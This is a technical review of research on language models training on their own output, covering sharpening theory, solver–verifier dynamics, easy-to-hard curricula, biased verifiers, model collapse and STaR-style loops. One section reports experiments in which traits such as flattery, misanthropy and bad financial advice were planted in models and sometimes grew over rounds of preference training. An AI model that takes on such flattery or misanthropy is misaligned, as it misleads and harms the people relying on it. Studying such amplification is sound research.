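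A model is called sharpened if, on all but a small share ε of questions, it gives the base model's most probable answer a probability of at least 1 − δ. When that probability is above one half, choosing the most likely token at each step always produces that answer.

One way to sharpen a model is to draw N answers to each question, keep the one to which the base model gives the highest probability, and fine-tune on the results. The cost depends on how often the base model produces its own best answer. Huang and colleagues capture this with the coverage coefficient,

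C = average over questions of 1/p(x),

where p(x) is the probability of the best answer to question x. If the best answer has a probability of 50% on half of the questions and 1% on the rest, C is (2 + 100)/2 = 51. The hard questions dominate the average, and for those it takes about 300 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing the best answer even once.

Huang and colleagues prove that this method needs a total number of samples roughly proportional to C/ε², if the network can represent the selected answers. They also prove that no method that draws a fixed number of samples per question from the base model can do much better in the worst case. Choosing the number of samples separately for each question reduces the 1/ε² factor to 1/ε. A form of reinforcement learning designed to explore unusual answers can reduce the dependence on C, but only when the set of possible models has a helpful structure.

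These guarantees apply to the most probable answer, which may be wrong. If a model gives a particular wrong answer 40% of the time and the right answer 30% of the time, perfect sharpening lowers its accuracy on that question from 30% to 0%. Huang and colleagues tested how well an answer's probability tracks its quality on seven models and six tasks. Choosing the most probable of 50 sampled answers often beat taking the most likely token at each step, so probability is a useful guide to quality in many cases.

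Under this theory, gains cannot compound across rounds because the base model fixes the target from the start. Once a model reaches that target, further sharpening does not improve it. Any gains before then come from raising the probability of answers the base model could already produce.

### A solver and a verifier that improve together

Training can also make a model a better judge, which would move the target. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, describe this with a pair of equations. Let S be the model's average uncertainty about the answers it samples, and V its average uncertainty about the answers it selects as best. Lower values are better, and the gap G = S − V drives the learning:

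dS/dt = −α(kG − b) and dV/dt = −β(kG − b).

The constants α and β set how quickly the solver and the verifier improve, k sets how strongly they respond to the gap, and b allows learning to stop before the gap is fully closed. Sun and colleagues assume that α is larger than β. The gap then shrinks exponentially, and both S and V level off. In total, the solver's uncertainty falls by

α/(α − β) × (G₀ − b/k),

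where G₀ is the gap at the start.

The solver's total gain is the initial gap multiplied by α/(α − β), where α is the solver's rate of improvement and β is the verifier's. If the verifier never improves (β = 0), the solver gains exactly the initial gap. If the verifier improves at half the solver's rate, the total gain is twice the initial gap, and at nine tenths of the solver's rate it is ten times the gap.

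The gains level off because of the assumption that α exceeds β. If β were larger, under the same equations the gap would widen and the gains would speed up until the uncertainty could fall no further. Whether a loop saturates therefore depends on which rate is larger in practice, which the equations don't determine.

The measurements favour the assumption for the models that Sun and colleagues tested. When they trained Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, for ten passes on mathematics problems, the gap narrowed and exponential curves accounted for over 90% of the variation in the uncertainties. But many other smooth curves that level off would also fit that well. Uncertainty is also an imperfect measure of ability, since a model can become more confident in a wrong answer. Phi-4-mini's accuracy rose from 30% to 45% on a set of competition problems, but it had trained on those same problems.

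Sun and colleagues extend the equations to loops that receive a limited number of answers from a stronger model. They treat those answers as a boost to the verifier and derive that, to a good approximation, the final result depends on the total amount of outside data and not on when it arrives. They tested this with answers from DeepSeek-V3. On the same competition problems, Llama-3.2-3B scored 49.2% without outside answers, 53.5% when they all arrived at the start, 52.7% when they were spread out evenly and 51.3% when they arrived late. The 2.2-point spread across the three schedules is sizeable compared with the average gain of 3.3 points. Each question kept its outside answer for the rest of the training, so early answers had more time to take effect.

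### Better models get more training data

With an outside verifier, a better model gets more of its answers accepted, and so has more data to train on in the next round. Chenruo Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, analyse this feedback. In each round the model answers n questions once each, a checker keeps the correct answers, and the model trains on those alone. If x is the model's current accuracy, its accuracy after the round is, with high probability, at least

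F(x) = 1 − γ − A/√(nx − B√n).

The product nx is the expected number of accepted answers, and B√n allows for an unlucky batch. The constant A is larger when there are more possible models that training could produce. γ is the share of questions that the theory cannot cover, for a reason explained below.

Dropping the two small corrections, γ and B√n, and setting A/√n to 0.2 simplifies the bound to F(x) = 1 − 0.2/√x. A model that starts at 10% accuracy then has a guaranteed accuracy of 37% after one round, followed by 67%, 76% and 77%, where the bound levels off. For a model that starts at 4%, the bound drops to zero after one round. With so few accepted answers, the theory can't rule out that the model learns something useless from them.

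Starting from 5%, the guaranteed gains grow at first, from 6 points in the first round to 28 in the second and 29 in the third, then fall to 8 in the fourth. Growing gains are one of the two signs of compounding, and they occur here because each round's accepted answers enlarge the next round's training set. The training set cannot keep growing, because the checker can never accept more than n answers.

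More questions per round make a large difference. The constant 0.2 shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, which gives the following limits.

| Questions per round | Constant in the bound | Lowest start from which the bound rises | Level at which it stalls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A quarter as many | 0.4 | none | none |
| As in the example | 0.2 | 4.4% | 77% |
| Four times as many | 0.1 | 1.0% | 89% |

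These figures are all lower bounds on performance, not forecasts. In the example, a model that starts at 90% is guaranteed only 79% after one round, but this doesn't mean it will get worse. A model that starts at 4% may also improve, though the theory doesn't guarantee it.

The guarantee also depends on a strong assumption about generalisation. Chenruo Liu and colleagues assume that on all but a share γ of the questions, the model's chance of success is at least a fixed fraction of its average accuracy. If that fraction is one half, a model that averages 60% must have at least a 30% chance on nearly every question. A model that always solves 60% of the questions and never solves the rest would violate this, unless γ were at least 40%. They therefore assume that progress on some questions spreads to almost all the others, which is the main point in dispute.

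The experiments match the broad pattern. They covered three rounds with six models on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. With 2,400 questions per round, the score of Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-weight model from Alibaba, rose from 27.5% to 28.7%, 29.8% and then 30.7%. With 600 questions per round, it fell to 21.6% in the first round and recovered only to 23.5%. Allowing up to 16 attempts per question yielded more correct answers and raised the final score to 32.9%. The two weakest models, which started at 3% and 6%, ended slightly below where they began.

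These results show little clear sign of the feedback. On GSM8K, no model gained more in its second round than in its first. On easier exercises from the DeepMind Mathematics dataset, four of the six models gained more in the second round, including Qwen3-8B, which gained 1.5, 4.2 and 1.9 points in successive rounds. The strongest of the four started at 97.9% and is included only because it lost 2.2 points in the first round. It ended about a point below its starting score.

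### Ordering questions from easy to hard

Since the number of accepted answers matters, it may help to start with easy questions. Chenruo Liu and colleagues compare two schedules with the same number of questions per round. One uses an even mixture of difficulty levels in every round, and the other works through the levels from easiest to hardest. They assume that a model's accuracy falls by a roughly constant ratio from each level to the next, and that this ratio stays about the same as the model improves.

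For example, suppose a model answers 8% of easy questions and 4% of hard ones correctly, for an average of 6%. The simplified bound guarantees an average of 53% after two rounds on the mixture. If the first round instead uses only easy questions, the bound guarantees 29% on those and, because the ratio between the two accuracies is constant, about 15% on the hard ones. A second round, on hard questions, then guarantees 48% on those and, by the same ratio, 72% on average.

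Easy-to-hard ordering works best when the step in difficulty is moderate. If the two levels were equally difficult, the schedules would be the same. If the model did ten times as well on the easy questions as on the hard ones, the first round would guarantee only 4% on the hard ones, too low for the second round to guarantee anything. The mixture would still guarantee 53%.

Chenruo Liu and colleagues derive two further conditions. The number of questions per round must exceed a threshold, and near that threshold the range of starting accuracies for which ordering provably helps shrinks very quickly. The ratio between levels should also be predictable, because the guarantee must cover the worst case.

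A constant ratio can't hold for long. If a model always does twice as well on easy questions as on hard ones, it can never score above 50% on the hard ones. The researchers therefore apply the assumption only to models that stay close to the starting point, so the theory doesn't describe a loop in which a model masters one level of difficulty after another.

Experiments with Qwen3-8B tested the idea on ten types of exercise, chosen because their difficulty levels differed measurably and the schedule had a noticeable effect. Strict easy-to-hard ordering beat mixing the levels on six types, by as much as 10.6 points, and did worse on four, by as much as 6.6 points. On nine of the ten types, the best schedule was a compromise that included every level in each round but gradually shifted towards harder questions. The theory compares only strict ordering and the mixture, so it doesn't explain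 why the compromise did better.

### Where an imperfect verifier leads

An answer key or a proof checker can be almost free of error, but a human judge or another model usually has some bias. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examines many rounds of retraining with a biased verifier. The paper uses linear regression, and the verifier has its own estimate of the correct weights. The verifier accepts a synthetic example if the label is close enough to the estimate's prediction, and it outputs only whether each example is accepted, not the estimate itself.

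Without a verifier, each round reproduces the previous weights apart from sampling noise. When a verifier filters the output, the accepted examples lie between the model's predictions and the verifier's, so retraining on them moves the model towards the verifier. Yi and colleagues prove that the distance between the two shrinks by at least a constant factor per round, apart from sampling noise, which disappears if the number of accepted examples keeps growing. The model converges to the verifier's estimate, and a stricter verifier speeds up convergence without changing the result.

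Whether this counts as improvement depends on where the model starts. Suppose the true value of a weight is 0, the verifier's estimate is 1, and every round halves the model's distance from that estimate. The table shows how far the model is from the true value.

| Starting value | Error at the start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | In the long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
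| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1 |
| −2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1 |

The model that starts at 3 improves and levels off. The model that starts at −2 improves for two rounds, then gets worse as it moves past the true value toward the verifier's estimate. The model that starts at 0.5 is already more accurate than the verifier, and every round makes it worse. A short experiment on the second model would show large gains but end before the decline.

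Even a biased verifier can help at first, because it reduces the random error that comes from a small original dataset. Yi and colleagues show that a single round improves the average result when this reduction outweighs the added bias and the batch of accepted examples is large enough. Even with a perfect verifier and unlimited samples, one round removes only part of the initial error, so several rounds are needed.

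A small image generator trained on 500 pictures of handwritten digits behaved similarly. In each of 40 rounds, a verifier trained on up to 60,000 real pictures picked the most realistic 10% of the generator's output for retraining. On a standard measure of image quality where lower is better, the generator's best score was 21.2, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained directly on all 60,000 pictures. The verifier had passed on much of what it had learned from the real pictures through its selections alone. With verifiers trained on fewer pictures, the gains stopped early or turned into losses.

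A strict verifier has drawbacks even if it makes no mistakes. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) analyses a verifier that has access to the correct answer and accepts any label within a chosen distance of it. A tighter limit makes the accepted labels more accurate but leaves fewer of them. It can also favour examples that the model already fits well, which add little to its training. When training updates only some of the weights, as in many low-compute fine-tuning methods, tightening the limit first lowers the error and then raises it again.

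Sheen and Zhou find that when training updates all the weights, the initial error shrinks by a constant factor per round if the limit is tight compared with the random variation in the model's labels. If the limit is loose relative to that variation, the initial error can't shrink quickly. Some randomness in the output is useful because it gives the verifier better and worse examples to choose between, and a moderate amount worked best in their simulations. They compare this randomness to a language model's sampling temperature and hold it constant across rounds. If retraining made a model's answers more alike each round, the verifier would have less and less to choose from.

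## Experiments with unchecked self-generated text

Without a verifier, a self-training loop should in theory slowly damage the model, starting with whatever is rare in the data. Some published experiments found gains, while others found collapse. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) suspected that differences in design explained the mixed results. Experiments that found collapse tended to use very small models, let them generate text freely, and measure how well they predicted ordinary text. Those that found gains tended to use stronger models, add chosen prompts or filters, and measure test scores. Nakamura and colleagues therefore ran capable models through a deliberately plain loop and measured both text prediction and test scores.

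### Three rounds with OLMo-2

They used two OLMo-2 models, with 7 billion and 13 billion weights, because the pretraining text is public. In each round, the current model wrote a billion tokens, starting from either an empty prompt or an opening of 3 or 64 tokens from the pretraining text, and then continued training on what it had written. The table gives the average score on six tests of knowledge, reasoning and reading.

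| Model and prompt | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7B, empty | 59.9 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 58.6 |
| 7B, 3 tokens | 59.9 | 59.2 | 58.7 | 58.4 |
| 7B, 64 tokens | 59.9 | 59.8 | 59.5 | 59.0 |
| 13B, empty | 65.3 | 64.5 | 64.2 | 63.6 |
| 13B, 3 tokens | 65.3 | 64.6 | 64.0 | 63.1 |
| 13B, 64 tokens | 65.3 | 64.0 | 63.9 | 63.6 |

The total drops are small, between 0.9 and 2.2 points, and Nakamura and colleagues report no repeat runs. But the average fell in all 18 rounds, which is very unlikely to happen by chance alone.

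Their other measure was perplexity. A perplexity of 11 means that the model's predictions of the next token are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 11 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. On the pretraining text, perplexity rose by 5 to 9% over the three rounds. In one table, the perplexity of the 13B model with an empty prompt improved from 9.61 to 9.32 in round one before getting worse. A second table lists a model with identical test scores, apparently the same one, whose perplexity rose from 10.50 to 10.60. The improvement therefore probably depends on which sample of text they used.

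The decline might have come from the extra training itself rather than from the self-generated text. To check, Nakamura and colleagues trained the original models for one round on a billion tokens of real text. With Dolmino, a corpus from the second stage of OLMo-2's pretraining, the 7B model scored 60.6, against 59.7 with its own text, and the 13B model scored 65.3, against 64.5. The main pretraining corpus, OLMo-Mix, is a fairer comparison because the models learned to generate text from it. The 13B model scored 65.1 with OLMo-Mix, which was 0.6 points higher than with its own text but still no improvement on the original model.

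The OLMo-Mix figure for the 7B model is hard to believe. The average rises from 59.9 to 66.3, higher than the untouched 13B model's average, and the score on one reading test from 40.7 to 59.8. The perplexity matches the Dolmino row to three decimal places. A mistake in the table is much more likely than a gain of that size from a billion tokens of familiar text.

Filtering by perplexity made little difference. The 7B model generated three times as much text, and the researchers kept the third with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity under that model. After one round, the average scores were 59.8, 59.9 and 59.5 respectively, so two of the filters avoided most of the loss but none produced a gain. Low quality seems a more likely cause of the decline than lack of variety. When GPT-4o compared passages as training data, it rated the pretraining corpus above the 7B model's unprompted text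 in 86% of pairs in round one and 98% in round three. A measure of how similar the texts were to one another didn't track the test scores, although it could easily miss the loss of rare facts.

### Why some collapses are much faster

Liu and Han (2026), in *Break Step*, traced one kind of rapid collapse to a software setting. A seed is a starting value that makes the random numbers used in sampling repeatable. In vLLM, a program for running language models, setting one seed for a batch gives every prompt in it the same random numbers at each step. If those numbers make a certain word likely to be picked as the fortieth token, it appears there in many unrelated texts. Training on those texts makes the word more likely, and if the next round reuses the seed, the same random numbers boost its chances again.

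Reusing one seed for three rounds reduced the share of unique four-word sequences in the output of StableLM-2-1.6B, a small open model, from 98% to 15%. With a new seed each round, shared by all prompts, the share ended at about 95%, and with a separate seed for every prompt it stayed above 99%. Liu and Han found signs of the same problem in another team's published data, where three quarters of the texts from one round occurred 54 to 60 times each. They didn't check how many other reports of fast collapse have this cause.

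Even with separate seeds, three of the eight models that Liu and Han tested became incoherent within three rounds, while the other five drifted slowly. One of the three, Granite-3.3-2B, ended up writing long runs of brackets and punctuation. The texts still differed from one another, so counting repeated phrases would not have revealed the problem.

Damage can also build up faster than it did in OLMo-2. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) compared self-trained models with control copies given the same amount of training on real text. After five rounds, the self-trained model's perplexity on real text was 2.13 times the control's for Pythia-160M, a very small model, and 1.46 times for Gemma-2-2B.

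### Whether gains need a human-designed pipeline

Nakamura and colleagues infer that collapse is inherent in plain self-training, and that reported self-improvement probably comes from human-designed pipelines that "inject external intelligence". They didn't run such a pipeline, so their experiment can't test the second claim. Other work suggests both claims are too strong.

*Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation* (2026) reports training models on their own raw solutions to programming problems, without running or checking the code. Qwen3-30B-Instruct's score on the coding test LiveCodeBench v6 rose from 42.4% to 55.3%. People still chose the problems and sampling settings, so the gain could be due to a human-designed pipeline, though a very simple one.

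Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, removed the prompts as well. Their models generated about 5 million tokens from only the start-of-text marker, then trained on them for 40 passes. Qwen2.5-0.5B improved on tests of reasoning, mathematics and code. The same amount of human-written text did not produce these gains, and text from other models helped less than the model's own. Text from a larger, more capable Qwen model with a different training history helped less than text from another model in Qwen2.5-0.5B's own series, so the gain doesn't seem to come simply from learning from better text.

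The result didn't carry over to LLaMA-3.2-1B, which gained nothing in mathematics and got worse at code. Even the Qwen model had one gain in mathematics that peaked early and then faded. Alemohammad and colleagues think self-training brings out abilities a model already has, which would make these gains an amplification of existing capability.

A gain in one round also doesn't show that further rounds would help. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) put SantaCoder, a small coding model, through five rounds. Without a filter, its score on one set of basic programming tasks fell from 29.4% to 1.9%. Every filtered version ended below its starting score, including those trained only on code that compiled. A filter based on the model's own perplexity became less reliable as the model deteriorated.

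How strongly a model is trained on its own text probably matters too. Alemohammad and colleagues ran their loop for only one round, with a learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights) 60 to 90 times lower than the peak rates in the OLMo-2 experiment. These results show that a model can improve by training on its own text without prompts or filters, but they don't show such gains building up from round to round.

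### Whether traits grow, and whether restarting matters

Self-training might also strengthen a model's habits. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) gave models one of seven traits, such as flattery, hopelessness or superstitious optimism, and then trained each new model on its predecessor's output. GPT-4o-mini used answers to 12 questions to score the trait, rather than ability, from 1 to 100. They counted a trait as amplified if, in round four or later, its score was at least 15 points higher than in the first model with the trait.

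When models trained on free-form documents and restarted from the base model each round, traits mostly persisted or faded, and only 12 of 270 trials met the threshold. Training on chat answers gave similar results, and the exceptions were fragile. In one case, superstitious optimism grew when the first model learned it from 24 examples but nearly disappeared by round six when the first model learned it from 26.

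Roe and colleagues repeated the chat runs in which a trait had grown. The growth recurred in 43 of 170 runs when they kept the same first model and used new random seeds, but in only 1 of 170 when they also retrained the first model. Models usually became less coherent as a trait grew, and one ended up writing almost nothing but lucky emojis.

The results changed with direct preference optimisation, a method that trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. In each pair, the latest model wrote the preferred answer and the original model wrote the rejected one, which imitates users who consistently prefer the newer model. When each round continued training the previous round's model, superstitious optimism and a mystical, effusive style grew across a wide range of settings, often without much loss of coherence. Misanthropy grew moderately, and a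 tendency to give bad financial advice hardly changed.

When each round restarted from the original model, the growth mostly disappeared. The one exception used an aggressive training schedule with many examples, and even then the trait stopped growing after the second round.

A simplified calculation shows why restarting could matter. If preference training doubles the odds of a trait that appears in 10% of answers, one round raises it to 18%. Three more rounds, each continuing from the last, raise it to 31%, 47% and 64%. If every round starts again from 10% and has the same effect, the trait stays at 18%.

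Roe and colleagues also trained one model on its own documents round after round without restarting, and found no clear growth. For hopelessness in chat answers, repeat runs with the original first model showed growth in 20 of 30 cases with restarts and 16 of 30 without. The growth under preference training therefore seems to require both a consistent push in one direction and weights that carry over between rounds.

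Restarting from the base model each round, rather than continuing from the previous round's model, seems to matter less for plain imitation. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) restarted from the same base model in each of ten rounds to separate damage in the data from drift in the weights. Liu and Han compared the two approaches directly on StableLM-2-1.6B, using separate seeds. Variety and perplexity were about the same after three rounds, and the continued version remained stable up to round five. This comparison covers only one small model. Singh and colleagues found that restarts improved transfer to other tasks, but their loop used checked answers.

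One compromise is to have the model that guides training change more slowly than the one being trained. Sick and colleagues use a teacher whose weights are a running average of the student's. In their loop, which selects its data, a small Gemma model rose from 37.5 to 47.7 on the knowledge test MMLU after seven rounds and was at 46.2 after both 12 and 20. When the teacher copied the student's current weights instead, the score reached only 38.1. Continuing from the latest model can therefore work, but it may require slowing the changes.

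### Strong skills and weak skills

An average score can hide opposite changes in different skills. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimated which skills Llama-3-8B-Instruct had mastered before and after training on accumulated synthetic data. On school-level word problems, skills that were already strong, such as handling money, improved, while some weak ones, including algebra and scheduling, got weaker. The researchers suggest that a model left to write its own questions favours what it already does well, so its weak skills get little useful practice.

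The estimates are rough. A language model labelled the skills each question requires, and the method assumes that a tested model fails 10% of the questions it has the skills for and guesses 10% of the others correctly. If a question requires only one skill, changing its answer from wrong to right can then raise the estimated chance that the model has that skill from 10% to 90%. The estimate is steadier with many questions per skill, but small changes in performance can still look large.

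Luo and colleagues designed KITE, a selection method, to counter this pattern. KITE identifies skills the model seems to lack and has the model write questions about them, raising the probability of less likely tokens somewhat as it writes. The model then answers each question ten times. KITE drops questions whose answers agree closely or differ widely, and keeps 500 of 2,000 in each round.

After five rounds, KITE had raised the average scores of five small models by 1.8 to 2.1 points. Training on the original human data alone raised them about half as much. Adding synthetic questions from two simpler methods to the same human data gave worse results than using the human data alone. In a longer run with one model, scores rose on every test through nine rounds, but the gains shrank.

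GPT-5 mini corrects the answers before training, so this loop is not unchecked. Luo and colleagues point out that the simpler methods received the same corrections and gained less, so the corrections alone cannot explain KITE's advantage. But KITE picks questions that are difficult for the model, where a stronger model's corrections help most. Its better selection may therefore have worked partly by transferring more knowledge from GPT-5 mini. Luo and colleagues also didn't re-estimate the individual skills after using KITE, so it's unclear whether the method strengthened the weak ones.

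### What short runs and small doses can show

Three rounds were enough to show that OLMo-2's scores fell, but not whether the decline would speed up or level off. With 64-token prompts, the 7B model lost 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 points in successive rounds, while the 13B model lost 1.3, 0.1 and 0.3. The 7B model's decline appears to be speeding up and the 13B model's levelling off, but either pattern could change in a fourth round.

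Short runs are also a weak test of the loss of rare knowledge. In the simplest theory, even a word that appeared only ten times in the original data has at least a 96% chance of surviving three rounds, and tests of common knowledge may miss the losses that do occur. Similarly, when Alemohammad and colleagues trained Pythia-6.9B on its own text, its score on a science test rose by about 2.5 points, but the number of passages it could reproduce word for word from three text sources fell from about 540 to 34. A model can lose exact wording without losing facts, and that loss may even be desirable, but the test scores did not reflect it.

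Chance matters more with very small datasets. In Roe and colleagues' document experiments, some traits grew with 30 examples per round but held steady or faded with 50. Sampling error would explain this, since a small batch can by luck contain an unusually strong version of a trait, which the next model copies. It would also explain why so few repeat runs showed the same growth. These trials are weak evidence of what would happen with the much larger datasets that companies use.

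Small gains need repeat runs for the same reason. Luo and colleagues trained with three random seeds and found that KITE's advantage exceeded the variation between runs on school-level word problems but not on graduate-level science questions, where they claim no significant gain. *Phantom Gains* (2026), an audit of self-improvement methods, reports that one of its measurements, how often models refused requests outside the training subject, did not reproduce across repeat runs.

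## Experiments with checked answers to a fixed set of questions

An answer key lets the loop exclude solutions with wrong final answers from training. For programming tasks, a set of tests serves the same purpose. Later versions of STaR have the model write several solutions to each question, often between 10 and 64, with enough randomness that they differ.

### STaR and ReST-EM, round by round

Zelikman and colleagues ran STaR on GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, which wrote only one solution per question in each round. It improved most clearly at addition. GPT-J started with less than 1% of two-digit sums right and almost none of the longer ones, and after 16 rounds it got 89.5% of sums of one to five digits right. Without the hints that gave it the correct answer to failed questions, the model improved at each length of sum only once it was good at sums one digit shorter,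 so early rounds made later ones possible. Addition was also close to ideal for this method, because a program could generate as many sums as the loop needed, and a mistake in the working nearly always leads to a wrong total.

On GSM8K's word problems, accuracy rose from 3.1% to 10.1% over 36 rounds. The last model was trained on solutions to only a quarter of the questions. A version with hints ran for ten more rounds and reached 10.7%. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each, accuracy rose from 36.6% to 68.8%, or 72.5% with hints. The hints supplied solutions to 8.5% of the CommonsenseQA questions but only 0.5% of the GSM8K ones, presumably because arguing for a given option is easier than finding a calculation that ends in a given number.

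Some of the gains in later rounds may have come from longer training rather than better data. Zelikman and colleagues increased the number of training steps by 20% each round. On GSM8K they capped the number at round 30, which had almost 200 times as many steps as the first round.

Singh and colleagues used a similar method, ReST-EM, on Google's much larger PaLM 2 models. In each round, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, or 64 to each of 2,342 introductory programming tasks from the APPS dataset. On MATH, the largest model scored 41% after the second round and 41.9% after the third. On APPS, the second round lowered the score. Accuracy on the training questions rose linearly on both datasets, while accuracy on new questions flattened or fell. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, which would be worse on APPS because it has about a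 third as many problems.

Three rounds also use three times as many samples as one, and the extra samples alone might explain the gain. To test this, Singh and colleagues drew three times as many solutions from the base model and trained once. That model scored 40.3%, 1.6 points below the three-round result. This is fairly direct evidence that an improved model produces better training data, but the effect is small and they did not repeat the runs. In another test, training on 4,000 questions gave a slightly lower score than training on 2,000, so differences of this size may be partly chance.

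### Where the kept answers come from

Simple arithmetic shows why later rounds add so little. Suppose a model answers each of 1,000 questions ten times, and the questions fall into three groups.

| Group | Questions | Pass rate | Correct answers | Questions with at least one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 400 | 80% | 3,200 | 400 |
| Medium | 300 | 20% | 600 | 268 |
| Hard | 300 | 0.5% | 15 | 15 |

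The easy questions supply 84% of the kept answers and the hard questions supply 0.4%, although the model has the least left to learn from the easy ones.

If training then raises the pass rate on the medium questions to 50% and leaves the rate on the hard ones unchanged, the second round will keep 1,500 answers to medium questions, up from 600. But the number of questions with at least one correct answer will rise only from 683 to about 715. Nearly all of the second round's data will be new solutions to questions the model has already trained on, and a third round will add almost no new questions. After that, progress depends on whether training on the other questions raises the pass rate on the hard ones.

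The results on MATH are consistent with this. Singh and colleagues had at least one correct solution for only about 5,000 of the 7,500 problems. The gains were largest on problems that the base model solved between 25% and 75% of the time.

Faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer does the most damage on hard questions. If 0.4% of all attempts succeed this way, such attempts make up 16 of the 3,200 kept answers to easy questions but 12 of the 15 kept answers to hard ones. Most of the few solutions that could teach the model something new would then contain faulty reasoning. The problem is worse with multiple-choice questions, since a random guess among five options is right 20% of the time.

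From the second round on, the model that writes the new solutions can also get an answer right by recalling one, because it has already trained on solutions to the same questions. Restarting from the base model each round doesn't prevent this, because the model that writes the second round's data has still trained on the first round's. Recall would explain why PaLM 2's training scores kept rising after its test scores had stopped. It may also partly explain why GPT-J could supply solutions for 25% of GSM8K's training questions but solved 10.1% of the test questions.

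Training only on successes can also make a model's confidence less informative. *EpiCaR* (2026), which uses STaR as a baseline, says such training often makes calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right, much worse.

### How quickly a model's own verdicts run out

Song and colleagues also used fixed questions, but in their main experiments the model judged its own answers, and the researchers used the answer key only to measure the results. This let them measure how much the model's judgments helped, separately from everything else that changes in training.

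The experiments used base models from seven families (Qwen-1.5, Qwen-2, Qwen-2.5, Llama-2, Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Yi-1.5), ranging from half a billion to 72 billion weights. The tasks were GSM8K, MATH, factual trivia questions and small sudoku puzzles. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and judged each answer once. In the simplest judging method, called multiple choice, the score was the probability the model gave to the word "Correct" rather than "Incorrect", with no written reasoning. In two other methods, the model reasoned in writing before giving either a yes-or-no verdict or a score out of ten. The fourth method was a knockout tournament between pairs of answers.

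The table shows the results for Qwen-1.5 on GSM8K when the filter kept answers that scored at least eight out of ten. The gap is the improvement in accuracy from filtering, and the relative gap compares it with the improvement still possible on each question.

| Weights | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Relative gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion | 11.3% | 0.0 | −0.1% |
| 1.8 billion | 32.8% | 1.0 | 3.1% |
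| 4 billion | 50.2% | 2.1 | 6.9% |
| 7 billion | 53.2% | 1.8 | 5.5% |
| 14 billion | 63.9% | 1.7 | 8.0% |
| 32 billion | 70.3% | 1.8 | 8.4% |
| 72 billion | 74.6% | 2.5 | 15.0% |

Song and colleagues report that the relative gap grows steadily with the amount of computation used in pretraining, and conjecture that it grows in proportion to the logarithm of that amount. The 7-billion model is a small exception. The gap itself stays around two points for models with 4 billion or more weights, so much of the growth in the relative gap comes from larger models having fewer wrong answers left to remove. The pattern did not hold for the chat versions of two Qwen families.

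They conclude that the smallest models cannot improve themselves. Their figures support this for Qwen-1.5-0.5B, but Qwen-2-0.5B had a positive gap on GSM8K in seven of eight settings, though most of these gaps were under one point. The gap was much larger with a stronger judge. It was 21.6 points when Qwen-2-72B scored Qwen-2-0.5B's answers and 0.6 when the small model scored its own.

On trivia, the gap was close to zero or negative for nearly every model, probably because checking an answer takes the same fact as giving it. On Sudoku, only a few of the largest models benefited, even though solutions are easy to check in principle. Filtering would have raised Qwen-2-72B's accuracy from 9% to 26%.

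Song and colleagues then ran the full loop on GSM8K with four Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion weights, using yes-or-no verdicts. The gap fell to almost zero within two or three rounds at every size. On MATH, where they ran three of the models, this took about four rounds. In the first round on GSM8K, the accuracy of the 7- and 14-billion-weight models rose by more than the gap. They traced the excess to the models learning to write their answers in the format the test required.

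A larger initial gap didn't lead to more useful rounds. With yes-or-no verdicts, the relative gap was 22% for the 72-billion-parameter model and 14% for the 7-billion one, but both gaps shrank at about the same rate. The judging method mattered more. For the 7-billion model, the initial gap was about 7 points with the multiple-choice method and about 4 with the yes-or-no method, yet the multiple-choice gap was almost gone after one round.

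Training on the filtered answers reduces the gap, and how much remains depends on how the gain is spread over the questions. Suppose a model answers each of two questions correctly half of the time. One judging method might raise accuracy among the kept answers to 100% on the first question and lower it to 20% on the second, for a gap of 10 points. Another might raise both to 55%, for a gap of 5. After training, the first method can add nothing on the first question and will probably lower accuracy on the second further, while the second method still has right and wrong answers to choose between on both. The measured effects differed in this way, with a standard deviation across questions of 16 points for the multiple-choice method and 6 for the yes-or-no method.

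When an answer key does the filtering, by contrast, some gap remains until the model always answers correctly. On a question that the model gets right 40% of the time, the gap is 60 points. If a loop with an answer key levels off, the more likely cause is therefore a shortage of useful questions or weak generalisation to new ones. Song and colleagues also found that the 7-billion-parameter model kept its ability to find rare correct answers when they used a key, but partly lost it when that model or the 72-billion-parameter one was the judge.

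### Longer runs with newer models

Costello, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Think, Prune, Train, Improve*, kept the amount of data constant so that a growing dataset couldn't explain the gains. In each round, a Gemma-2 model wrote ten solutions to every training question. The researchers kept at most one correct solution per question and continued training the latest model on 2,000 randomly selected solutions for GSM8K or 1,000 for CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. They discarded the previous round's data. The table shows single-attempt accuracy in percent.

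| Model and test | Base | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 billion, GSM8K | 41.9 | 52.5 | 56.0 | 56.9 | 57.6 |
| 9 billion, GSM8K | 66.4 | 81.1 | 82.3 | 82.4 | not run |
| 2 billion, CodeContests | 0.90 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.14 |
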